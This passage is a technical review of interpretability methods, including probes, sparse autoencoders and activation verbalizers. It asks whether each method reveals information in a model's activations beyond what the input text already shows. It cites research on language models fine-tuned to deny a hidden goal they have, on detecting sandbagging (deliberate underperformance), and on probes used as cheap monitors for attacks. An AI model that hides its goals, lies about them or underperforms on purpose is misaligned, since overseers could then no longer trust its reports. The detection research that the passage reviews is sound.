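McKenzie and colleagues averaged the probe's and the language model's scores for the uncertain cases. For a given computing budget, the cascade beat either method alone, even when the language model was small and performed worse than the probe. They conclude that the two methods capture complementary information. This is plausible, but averaging two imperfect scores often helps simply because their random errors partly cancel. Averaging the scores of two different models that read only the text would show how much of the gain depends on activations.

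In the Gemini study, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they had a lower error than Flash alone, though the error bars overlap. The probe was trained on labeled attacks and the researchers tuned its thresholds on validation data, whereas Flash used a fixed prompt. A Flash model fine-tuned on the same examples would be a fairer baseline for measuring the information the probe adds.

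The case for probes is much stronger on cost. A probe reuses activations that the target model has to compute anyway, so the only extra expense is a small classifier. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at about a millionfold over language-model monitors of similar accuracy, and Kramár and colleagues put it at more than 10,000-fold. Their cascade with Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as sending Flash every request. A company that can't afford to have a second model read all its traffic may catch more attacks with a probe, even if the probe detects nothing the second model would have missed.

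### The same words, true for one model and false for another

A text reader can do no better than chance when the same sentence is a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this case with two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B that denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Since the text gives no clue, the probe's score measures what the activations add.

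If one model supplies the lies and another the honest denials, a detector can separate them just by telling the models apart. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report that their text-based detector for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) caught 89% of cases when the examples came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

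That shortcut is less likely in the hidden-goal test. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 150,000 transcripts, mostly ones in which the text itself shows whether a statement is false, so learning which model was speaking would not have helped the probes predict the labels. They also compared each model's denials of a goal it had with its denials of goals it didn't have. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models and 0.63 for the worst, a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The AUROC for that model rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior, which the researchers take as a sign that the model did not otherwise represent itself as having the goal.

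The test on political censorship is weaker evidence of hidden information. Probes detected false answers from Chinese models with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had labeled the answers by reading them, so a reader who doesn't share the censorship could already identify the false ones from the text.

Information missing from the transcript may still be available without a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each hidden-goal model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies. This method requires access to output probabilities but not to activations. Across the eight models, its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

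## Sparse dictionaries: do the features reflect the model or the text?

A probe can find only the property that researchers train it to predict. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels, hoping that its latents will match whatever concepts the target model uses. They then name each latent based on the texts that activate it, so they can easily mistake a pattern in the text for a concept in the model.

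### How latents get their labels

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of latent values zⱼ, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions dⱼ plus a constant b:

x̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ + b.

Training adjusts both parts to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

over many activations. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps most latents at zero. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations of 2,304 numbers from the model Gemma-2-2B.

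People can't label that many latents by hand, so a language model does it. Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 texts on which a latent was most active and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description. They then gave a separate copy the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to pick out those that did. The latent's label score is the share of texts this copy got right.

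Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call this kind of test detection. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees highlighted words and decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. They also propose a test without labels, in which the judge sees five texts and picks out the one that does not activate the latent. People picked correctly 64% of the time across 105 latents, where guessing would give 20%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, so a language model seems a reasonable substitute for a human judge.

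But all these tests measure only whether a latent follows a recognizable pattern in text. Suppose a latent is active only on the word "nurse". The label "the word nurse" would get a nearly perfect score, but a reader of the biography would learn nothing new from the label.

Such latents may be common. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) found that many latents in a public SAE for GPT-2 small mostly follow simple statistics of the input, and they estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens. They attribute this to the training data, where some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so an SAE can cut its error a lot by memorizing the frequent ones. The count depends heavily on the definition, though. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) requires a latent to meet three strict criteria and flags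 only 1.48% of latents in GPT-2 small.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

If label scores reflect what a model has learned, they should be lower for an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the trained network with untrained ones, as in the earlier checks on probes. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

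| Version of the model | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | The original weights from before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, but the trained word vectors at the input and output stay |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random input vector |

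The noise control breaks the link between a word and its vector, so a latent has no consistent signal to follow.

Heap and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each version at several layers and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and took the fuzzing test. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Standard measures of how well an SAE rebuilds activations were also often similar for trained and randomized models. The randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that found a clear gap for a one-layer model. So the label score seems to become less informative as models grow, at least in this family. A sample of 100 latents is enough to compare averages but could easily miss a small group of unusual latents.

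The published examples show how a random network can score well. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent was active on "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a version with every weight randomized, another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The networks' activations preserved the word but did not distinguish its meanings, and the SAE picked up the word. But the label for the first latent mentions people who train others. That meaning came from the model that wrote the label, since the untrained network had not learned it.

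### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. Take the texts on which a latent is most active, and let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent active on a single token has p = 1 and an entropy of 0 bits. If its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits, the same as for eight equally likely occupations. If 90% of the activation is on one token and the rest is spread evenly over seven others, the entropy is only about 0.75 bits, so weak activation on a few other tokens adds little.

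This measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. Entropy tended to be lower in the randomized models, and their latents did not become more complex with depth.

We can't conclude anything from high entropy alone, because the noise control's entropy was consistently high. Comparing each latent's entropy with its label score on the largest model is more useful. In the randomized versions, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have less accurate labels. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and accurate labels.

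A reader may learn nothing new even from those latents. A latent active equally on "nurse", "ward", "matron" and five other hospital words has an entropy of 3 bits, but a list of those eight words would reproduce it.

As a further check, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes training several SAEs from different random starts to see which latents reappear. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high label scores, but their latents did not recur. Recurrence is good evidence that a latent isn't an artifact of one training run, but the latent could still be a word detector.

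### Freezing the dictionary instead

Korznikov and colleagues kept the target model unchanged and froze parts of the SAE at random values. One version has a frozen decoder, so its directions never change. Another has a frozen encoder, which largely fixes in advance what activates each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

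Besides label scores, they used two common benchmarks. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates examples of a concept from other texts, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Causal editing replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

| SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
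|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the frozen SAEs score 0.87 for labels, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, while the fully trained SAE scores 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. This slightly overstates how well the frozen SAEs perform, because the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and neither does as well on the other benchmark. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. So learning the dictionary does help, but a mostly random dictionary reaches most of the trained one's score.

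The "soft-frozen" constraint also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new one perpendicular to it. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which caps the new part at 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so their conclusion mostly holds.

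They suggest that the dictionary's size explains much of the probing result, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. Their experiment with artificial data shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. They mixed 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, into vectors of 100 numbers. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

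A frozen SAE still receives activations from a trained model, so if it scores nearly as well as a fully trained SAE, the dictionary's learning contributed little to the score. An SAE trained on a randomized transformer learns as usual, so if it scores nearly as well as one trained on the real model, the model's learning contributed little. Like the controls for probes, neither test replaces a text-only baseline.

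### Subtracting the current word

Dooms and Wilhelm tried to remove the effect of single words directly, by adding a lookup table to the SAE:

x̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ + b + w(t).

Here w(t) is a vector stored for the current token t. It starts as the activation the model produces when it reads t with no context, and training then adjusts it. The latents no longer need to rebuild what the token alone predicts, which can be a large part of the activation. In every model and layer tested, more than 20% of activations at the end of a prompt were closest to the context-free activation of the prompt's last token or a near-identical token.

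On GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table rebuilt activations as well as those without it, using about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 latents from each SAE, without knowing which one they came from, on a scale from 1 (single words) to 5 (deep meaning). The average for the TopK SAE rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table, though they call these ratings preliminary.

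In the online discussion *Do you have a dictionary-size to CE-added plot?*, a commenter pointed out that the improvement might come just from the table adding an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The reply was that an SAE with a table beat one with eight times as many latents and no table. In GPT-2 small, the table's roughly 50,000 entries would make the two SAEs about equal in total size, so extra entries alone probably don't explain the gain.

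The same subtraction works for a single latent. Let a be its value and t the current token. The variance of a splits into two parts:

Var(a) = Var(E[a | t]) + E[Var(a | t)].

The first part of the variance is the variation between different tokens, which a lookup table can predict. The second is the variation among occurrences of the same token, which must come from context. Dividing the second part by the total gives the share of variance left once the token is known.

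Suppose "nurse" makes up a tenth of the tokens in a small test set. If a latent has the value 10 on every "nurse" and 0 elsewhere, subtracting each token's average leaves no variance. If the latent is instead 10 only on the half of occurrences that refer to a person, and 0 on the other half, as in "nurse a drink", the total variance is 4.75 and the variance within tokens is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, so 53% is left. Researchers should compute each token's average on separate texts, because the latent's value on a token that occurs only once always equals that token's average.

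A latent with much variance left responds to context. A reader of the sentence also has that context, so this measure is only a first filter.

### Sparse probing against simpler features

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with the target model's own neurons, the individual units inside its feed-forward layers, which can serve as features without an SAE. They also tested the neurons of a model with random weights.

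| Features | Gemma-2-2B, labels / sparse probing | Llama-3.1-8B, labels / sparse probing |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| The model's neurons | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.88 |
| Only its ten most active neurons | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Neurons of a random network | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.84 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing, so the random network's neurons achieve 86% of the SAE's lead over guessing on Gemma and 89% on Llama. Label scores separated trained from random networks more clearly in Ye and colleagues' study than in Heap and colleagues' study. The two results don't conflict, because Ye and colleagues did not train an SAE on the random network.

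They also had one person inspect 50 SAE latents and 50 ordinary neurons without knowing which were which. Nine latents and eight neurons represented a higher-level concept, while 35 latents and 36 neurons had no clear pattern. Ye and colleagues cite other studies in which SAE latents had no clear advantage over linear probes on the raw activations, and sometimes did worse.

The benchmark's concepts include professions, sentiment, news topics and programming languages, all of which a reader can identify from the text. A random network scores high on the benchmark, which suggests that word counts would do well too. Conditional probing with word counts as the baseline would show what the latents add beyond those counts.

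### Cue words and "reasoning" latents

Some studies claim to have found latents for more abstract things, such as reasoning. They usually compare texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with texts that don't, and pick the latents whose activity differs most. But reasoning texts are also full of words like "wait" and "let's", so a latent that responds only to one of those words would be picked too.

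Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show mathematically why an SAE might prefer such cue words. Suppose an activation during reasoning has a fixed part for the cue, and a part of size b that varies over m directions because there are many ways to phrase the same step. With penalty λ, the SAE keeps on average at most this share of the varying part's squared length:

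√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / 2b.

If λ is half of b, the limit is 48% for 16 directions and 0.3% for 144. The penalty removes many small contributions but keeps a single large, steady one. The proof assumes an ideal dictionary, so it shows a tendency, not what any particular SAE learned.

They then tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, found the words that activated each latent most, and inserted a few of those words into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became more active, including those with an average rise of as little as 0.2 standard deviations. For the three main models, 23% to 66% of the latents rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

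Of the latents that did not respond to inserted words, 248 went through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern each latent was following, then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they should no longer activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning latent. Some responded to openers such as "Let's break down" in any kind of text.

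The test gives Gemini up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a latent must pass every round. It would help to know whether latents with an undisputed meaning can pass. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which a test of individual latents would miss. Still, the word-insertion test takes less work and is worth running on any latent with an ambitious label. For "nursing and ward work", one could insert "ward" into a text about a court case, and rewrite a nurse's biography without any hospital words.

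Even a latent that passed would mostly report that a text contains reasoning, which its reader can already see.

### Latents that pass harder tests

Both Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues criticize the benchmarks, but neither group concludes that SAEs learn nothing. An average over randomly chosen latents can hide a few that reflect the model's computation. The latents with high entropy and accurate labels in the trained Pythia model are one sign that some do. Experiments that change the model's activations provide stronger evidence.

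*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These latents are hard to label and can look like training errors. Sun and colleagues removed the directions they use from the activations and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, so dense latents reflect something in the activations themselves.

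Some features track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. This information may be useful to the model, but a reader can get it by counting words in the text. Other features come in pairs that seem to mark which of two topics is current, and the topics change from text to text. One pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another.

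Sun and colleagues pushed the activations toward one side of such a pair and had a language model judge which topic the continuation matched. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge found the match unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. No fixed label fits these latents, so they would probably get poor label scores even though their directions can change what the model writes. We therefore can't conclude from a low label score that a latent is meaningless, or from a high one that the model learned anything.

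Two latents near the end of Gemma 2 2B are the best candidates for features that carry information about the model. Their combined activity closely tracks how uncertain the model is about its next token. Removing the direction of one of them changed that uncertainty far more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The effect shrank when the researchers held a later scaling step fixed, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step. A reader can't see the model's uncertainty in the input text but can calculate it from the output probabilities. For someone who has those probabilities, the latents add little about how confident the model is, though they can help explain how it sets its confidence.

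## Activation verbalizers compared with a reader of the text

An SAE produces a list of latents that someone still has to label, while an activation verbalizer writes the description itself. This description is easier to read, but its source is harder to trace. If a verbalizer prints "the user is a nurse", that description may come from the target model's computation, from the input text that the activations preserve, or from something the verbalizer learned in training.

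### Three ways to feed activations to a second model

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, copy one activation from one run into another.

1. Run the target model on the input and save the activation at one token and layer, for example at the last word of "United States".
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x".
3. Run the verbalizer on this prompt up to a chosen layer, and replace its activation at "x" with the saved one.
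4. Let the verbalizer continue the text.

The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model, so it needs no extra training. It receives nothing from the original input except the copied activation. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the verbalizer's remaining layers can add information. If the activation conveys only "United States", the verbalizer can still produce "New York City" from what it learned in training.

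SelfIE works in much the same way. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put the activation in the place of a message and prompt the model to summarize it. The model often keeps writing after it has used up what the activation contains, so they give each word a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words, no activation).

If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the score helps show whether the activation contained the whole sentence or only the mountain's name. But it can't identify facts the verbalizer adds from its own training. Suppose an activation conveys only the name "Marlowe House", and the verbalizer has learned that this is a nursing agency. The activation makes the word "nursing" more likely, so the word gets a high score even if the target model has learned nothing about the agency.

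An ordinary language model isn't trained to take activations from its middle layers as input. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, therefore fine-tune the verbalizer with a method they call Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). In the training data, an instruction tells an assistant to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the verbalizer learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations of all tokens at one layer. Some examples leave out the instruction's activations, so the verbalizer can't always answer by reading the instruction's words.

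Early tests did not show whether these methods beat a reader of the text. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of twelve tasks, and named a company's chief executive correctly 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe. But half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also kept only facts that the target model produced from a text prompt, so a copy of the model that read the question would have done very well. SelfIE's main accuracy test was about the state of objects in a text game, which the game's text already determines.

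### The text-only run

Li and colleagues made the missing comparison on six fact-extraction tasks from the earlier work, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target model and verbalizer. In one example, the input is a fragment about "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and the question is what the official currency is. The text-only reader was the same Llama model without fine-tuning, given the input text and the question but no activations.

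| Task (number of questions) | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country (128) | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from (36) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays (1,344) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays (1,088) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product (864) | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation a star belongs to (176) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
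| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Average with Ministral 8B instead of Llama | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The scores for LIT and Patchscopes are averages over activations from the first 15 layers. Patchscopes did worse than the text reader even with 32 attempts per question. It was also unstable, and its average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel.

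Despite the tie with the text reader, LIT was significantly better on the two athlete tasks, which are also the largest. If every question counts equally, LIT leads by about 0.71 to 0.66. Both started from the same weights, so this lead can't come from facts that the text reader lacks. LIT might benefit from work that the target model has already done on the athlete's name, or simply from giving shorter answers, which the 20-token scoring favors. With Ministral, the text reader was ahead on the athletes' sport and by about 0.03 over all the questions, so LIT's advantage doesn't seem dependable.

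A tie like this shows that the benchmark can't detect privileged information, but the verbalizer may still have conveyed some. A model with the same weights can answer these questions from the text, so activations can add little. The comparison also subtracts one method's score from the other's, so it could miss questions that only LIT got right.

### Rebuilding the input from activations

Li and colleagues next tested whether text inversion could account for the verbalizers' scores. They trained models on 8.8 million passages of web text to reconstruct an input from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text to a language model that received no activations and asked it the same questions.

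Text reconstructed from the activations of all tokens scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely two texts match word for word. The best score from the last token's activation alone was 13. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was reconstructed almost exactly from the full set, but the last activation alone gave "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which kept the sentence structure and the year but not the name.

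| Source of the answer | Average over the six tasks |
|---|---|
| LIT, all activations from layer 15 | 0.61 |
| Llama reading text rebuilt from all activations | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes, one activation, 32 attempts | 0.38 |
| Patchscopes, one activation from layer 15, one attempt | 0.10 |
| Llama reading text rebuilt from one activation | 0.31 |

Someone with only the reconstructed text can therefore do about as well as LIT, and three times as well as Patchscopes when Patchscopes gets a single attempt. LIT did stay ahead of inversion on both athlete tasks (0.68 against 0.58, and 0.83 against 0.76), so Li and colleagues' statement that inversion always outperforms verbalization when both use the same layer isn't quite right for LIT.

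On the same reconstructed text, the Llama reader fine-tuned on LIT's training questions averaged only 0.54, mostly because it scored 0.39 on the athletes' sport. That low score may be an accident of training, since the Ministral version scored 0.77 on the same task, but either way LIT's lead on athletes remains unexplained.

Successful inversion shows that a verbalizer could get its answers from the input text, but not that it does. However, one published output suggests that LIT relies on the input's wording. In the New Zealand example, LIT answered a question about the official currency with the fifty-cent coin itself. When the question used the term "monetary unit" instead, LIT correctly answered with the New Zealand dollar.

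### Invented people

A test for privileged information needs facts that neither the text nor the verbalizer contains. Li and colleagues created such facts with PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on them. They then gave the target model only "My name is" and a person's name, and passed the activations to a verbalizer that had not been trained on the biographies.

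The dataset has three versions. In the plain version, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes at random, which makes Mohammad Aziz a Frenchman who likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, including the names. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

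| Version (Llama, average over six attributes) | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the plain version, LIT scored twice as high as the text reader. The gap was even larger for Ministral, where LIT named every country correctly and the text reader only 3% of them. But LIT's score for countries fell to 1% on the shuffled version, which suggests that it wasn't reading the target's knowledge. It seems to have scored higher on the plain version by guessing countries from names and answering briefly, while the text reader often refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit.

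Patchscopes still scored 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board game on the shuffled version. To see whether repeated guessing could explain this, Li and colleagues prompted a text-only Llama as many times as Patchscopes had attempts, and counted a question as correct if any of the answers was right. Llama scored 0.19 on both, and close to zero on the attributes where Patchscopes also failed. There aren't many popular sports and board games, so most of the Patchscopes score on them probably comes from lucky guesses.

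Li and colleagues also compared LIT's answers about the target model trained on shuffled facts with the original, unshuffled attributes. LIT's answers matched the original countries 94% of the time and the shuffled ones 3% of the time. The target had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, for example, but LIT's answers still followed the countries that people's names suggested. The match with the original countries was lower, at 72%, when the target had learned those countries. They conclude that the verbalizer was using its own knowledge. The target's activations may also have carried the usual association between Aziz's name and Pakistan, which fine-tuning may not have erased. Even in that case, LIT missed what the target had learned about him.

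The fantasy version leaves almost no room for lucky guesses, because a model that hasn't been taught the link is very unlikely to connect Gravos Brixuna with Veloria. Any score clearly above zero would be strong evidence that the verbalizer conveyed something the target had learned. Both methods scored 0.00 on all six attributes with Llama, and did the same with Ministral except for one accidental match inside a longer word. Yet the target model had learned many of these facts. When prompted directly, it completed 86% of the countries and between 50% and 92% of the other attributes.

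Prompting the target model reveals most of these facts, so even a high fantasy score would have shown only that the verbalizer can report facts this particular model has learned, not that it provides privileged information.

### When the verbalizer knows more than the target

The reverse experiment used an ordinary Llama as the target model and a verbalizer trained on an extended fantasy dataset. The target had no information about the people in that dataset, so a verbalizer that reported only the target's information would have been right no more often than chance. Li and colleagues said such a verbalizer should score zero, but the dataset had at most ten possible values for each attribute, so guessing among them would be right about one time in ten. LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. LIT gave the correct favorite food 45% of the time.

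The verbalizer probably combines text inversion with its own memory, recovering enough of the person's name from the target's activations to recall what it learned about that person. In the Marlowe House example, a tool could print "the model believes the user is a nurse" when the target has no information about what Marlowe House is. If the user really is a nurse, checking the line against the user's job would not reveal the error. The line would mislead someone auditing the target's knowledge or assumptions.

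Another test used an ordinary Llama verbalizer to describe people from the shuffled dataset, once from the activations of an ordinary target and once from those of a target that had learned the shuffled facts. Accuracy was between 1% and 3% in both cases, so what the target had learned made no visible difference to the descriptions. When both the target and the verbalizer had learned the facts, accuracy was between 19% and 35%, depending on the layer.

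The verbalizer's prompt can also introduce errors. When Li and colleagues stated a wrong answer as certain in the question about the New Zealand coin, LIT's answer repeated the error, giving the official currency as "indeed the Shekel". When they suggested the forint more tentatively, LIT's answer corrected the error. A researcher who asks a verbalizer whether the target is hiding a particular goal could run into the same problem.

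Using a verbalizer from another model family does not solve these problems. LIT scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six original tasks when it used a Ministral verbalizer on Llama's activations, and one of its answers placed paella in Japan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might help.

### Whether the facts were there to read

A score of zero on the fantasy version has at least three possible causes. The verbalizer may not use the information in the activations, it may be unable to put that information into words, or the activations may not contain the fact in a usable form. The third is possible because the target had processed only a name when the researchers saved its activations, and it may retrieve a person's favorite food only after it processes a question about food.

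An experiment with the extended fantasy dataset of 200 people helps separate these causes. Li and colleagues trained the target on all 200 and the verbalizer on 160, then had the verbalizer describe the other 40. The verbalizer's training had therefore covered what zephyrball was, but not which of those 40 people played it. Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on activations for the 160 people and tested it on the same 40.

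| Attribute | Patchscopes | LIT | Linear probe | Target when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that verbalizers work only when they share the target's knowledge. But the verbalizer had learned nothing about these 40 people, so any accuracy above guessing must have come from the activations. LIT averaged 0.24, compared with about 0.10 for guessing if the ten values were equally common. This may be the study's best evidence that a verbalizer can convey what a target model has learned, provided the verbalizer has the vocabulary. The evidence is weak because each score rests on only 40 people, and Patchscopes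 could guess many times among ten values. Running the same verbalizer on the same 40 people with a target that had never learned about them would show how much of the scores came from guessing.

The probe's low scores support the idea that the facts were hard to extract by any method. The target answered 97% of the questions about sport when prompted, but the probe found only a quarter of those answers in the activations. It would be unfair to blame LIT for missing facts that a classifier trained to find them also missed. But the probe was also weak. It had about 16 training examples for each possible answer, used only the last token's activation of 4,096 numbers, and stopped after five rounds of fitting. A better probe might have found more, so we don't know how many of the answers could be extracted.

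*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem about a rebuilt version of the shuffled test. Verbalizers with broader training recovered some of the fine-tuned facts on that version, which is a good reason not to generalize too far from the zero scores. Li and colleagues also tested only models with about 8 billion parameters and, for LIT, one training set. Li and colleagues' experiments do show that these verbalizers can report their own knowledge as the target model's, and that the benchmarks then in use could not reveal this.

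### Testing a verbalizer

The experiments can be turned into a procedure for any new verbalizer.

| Run | What to do | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Give the verbalizer's base model the input and the question, without activations | If it does as well, the questions can't show what the activations add |
| Inversion | Rebuild the input from the activations and answer from the rebuilt text | If it does as well, recovering the text is enough to explain the score |
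| Target knows more | Teach the target facts that the verbalizer has never seen | Correct answers beyond guessing come from the target |
| Verbalizer knows more | Teach the verbalizer facts that the target has never seen | Correct answers beyond guessing come from the verbalizer |

In the third run, researchers should first check that the target learned the facts by prompting it, and train a probe on enough examples to estimate how much information about the facts can be read from the activations. It also helps to teach the verbalizer the vocabulary without the facts, as in the test on 40 people, because a score of zero is otherwise hard to interpret.

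The third and fourth runs must be used together. A verbalizer that outputs "unknown" for everything would pass the fourth but be useless, while one that passes only the third can report information the target has but may also attribute information to it that it lacks.

Fine-tuning a target on invented people takes substantial resources and is somewhat artificial. As a less demanding alternative, Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when both read the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer once it receives the target's activations, neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge easily explains the change. Giving the verbalizer activations from other questions would still be a useful control.

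## Activation oracles: tests in which the text cannot give the answer

The verbalizers in the tests on invented people had either no special training or training on a single dataset. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which they trained on a much broader mix of tasks. But most of their training is predicting the words around an activation, which is also practice in text inversion. To find out whether oracles convey anything beyond the text, researchers need questions whose answers can't be inferred from the text.

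### How an oracle learns

As described earlier, an oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that receives activations at reserved places in its prompt. The prompt also names the layer they came from and ends with a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At each reserved place, the oracle's own activation h changes to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the target's activation and ‖v‖ its length. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of v, scaled to a length it can handle.

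The roughly one million training examples cover three tasks. In the first, the oracle answers LatentQA's questions about system prompts. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In the third, which supplies about 600,000 of the examples, it gets the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them.

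The oracle is never asked to predict the tokens whose activations it gets. Karvonen and colleagues correctly say this forces it to rely on information in the activations, but much of that information is earlier text. Predicting the preceding tokens is text inversion by definition, and knowing them also helps the oracle predict the following ones.

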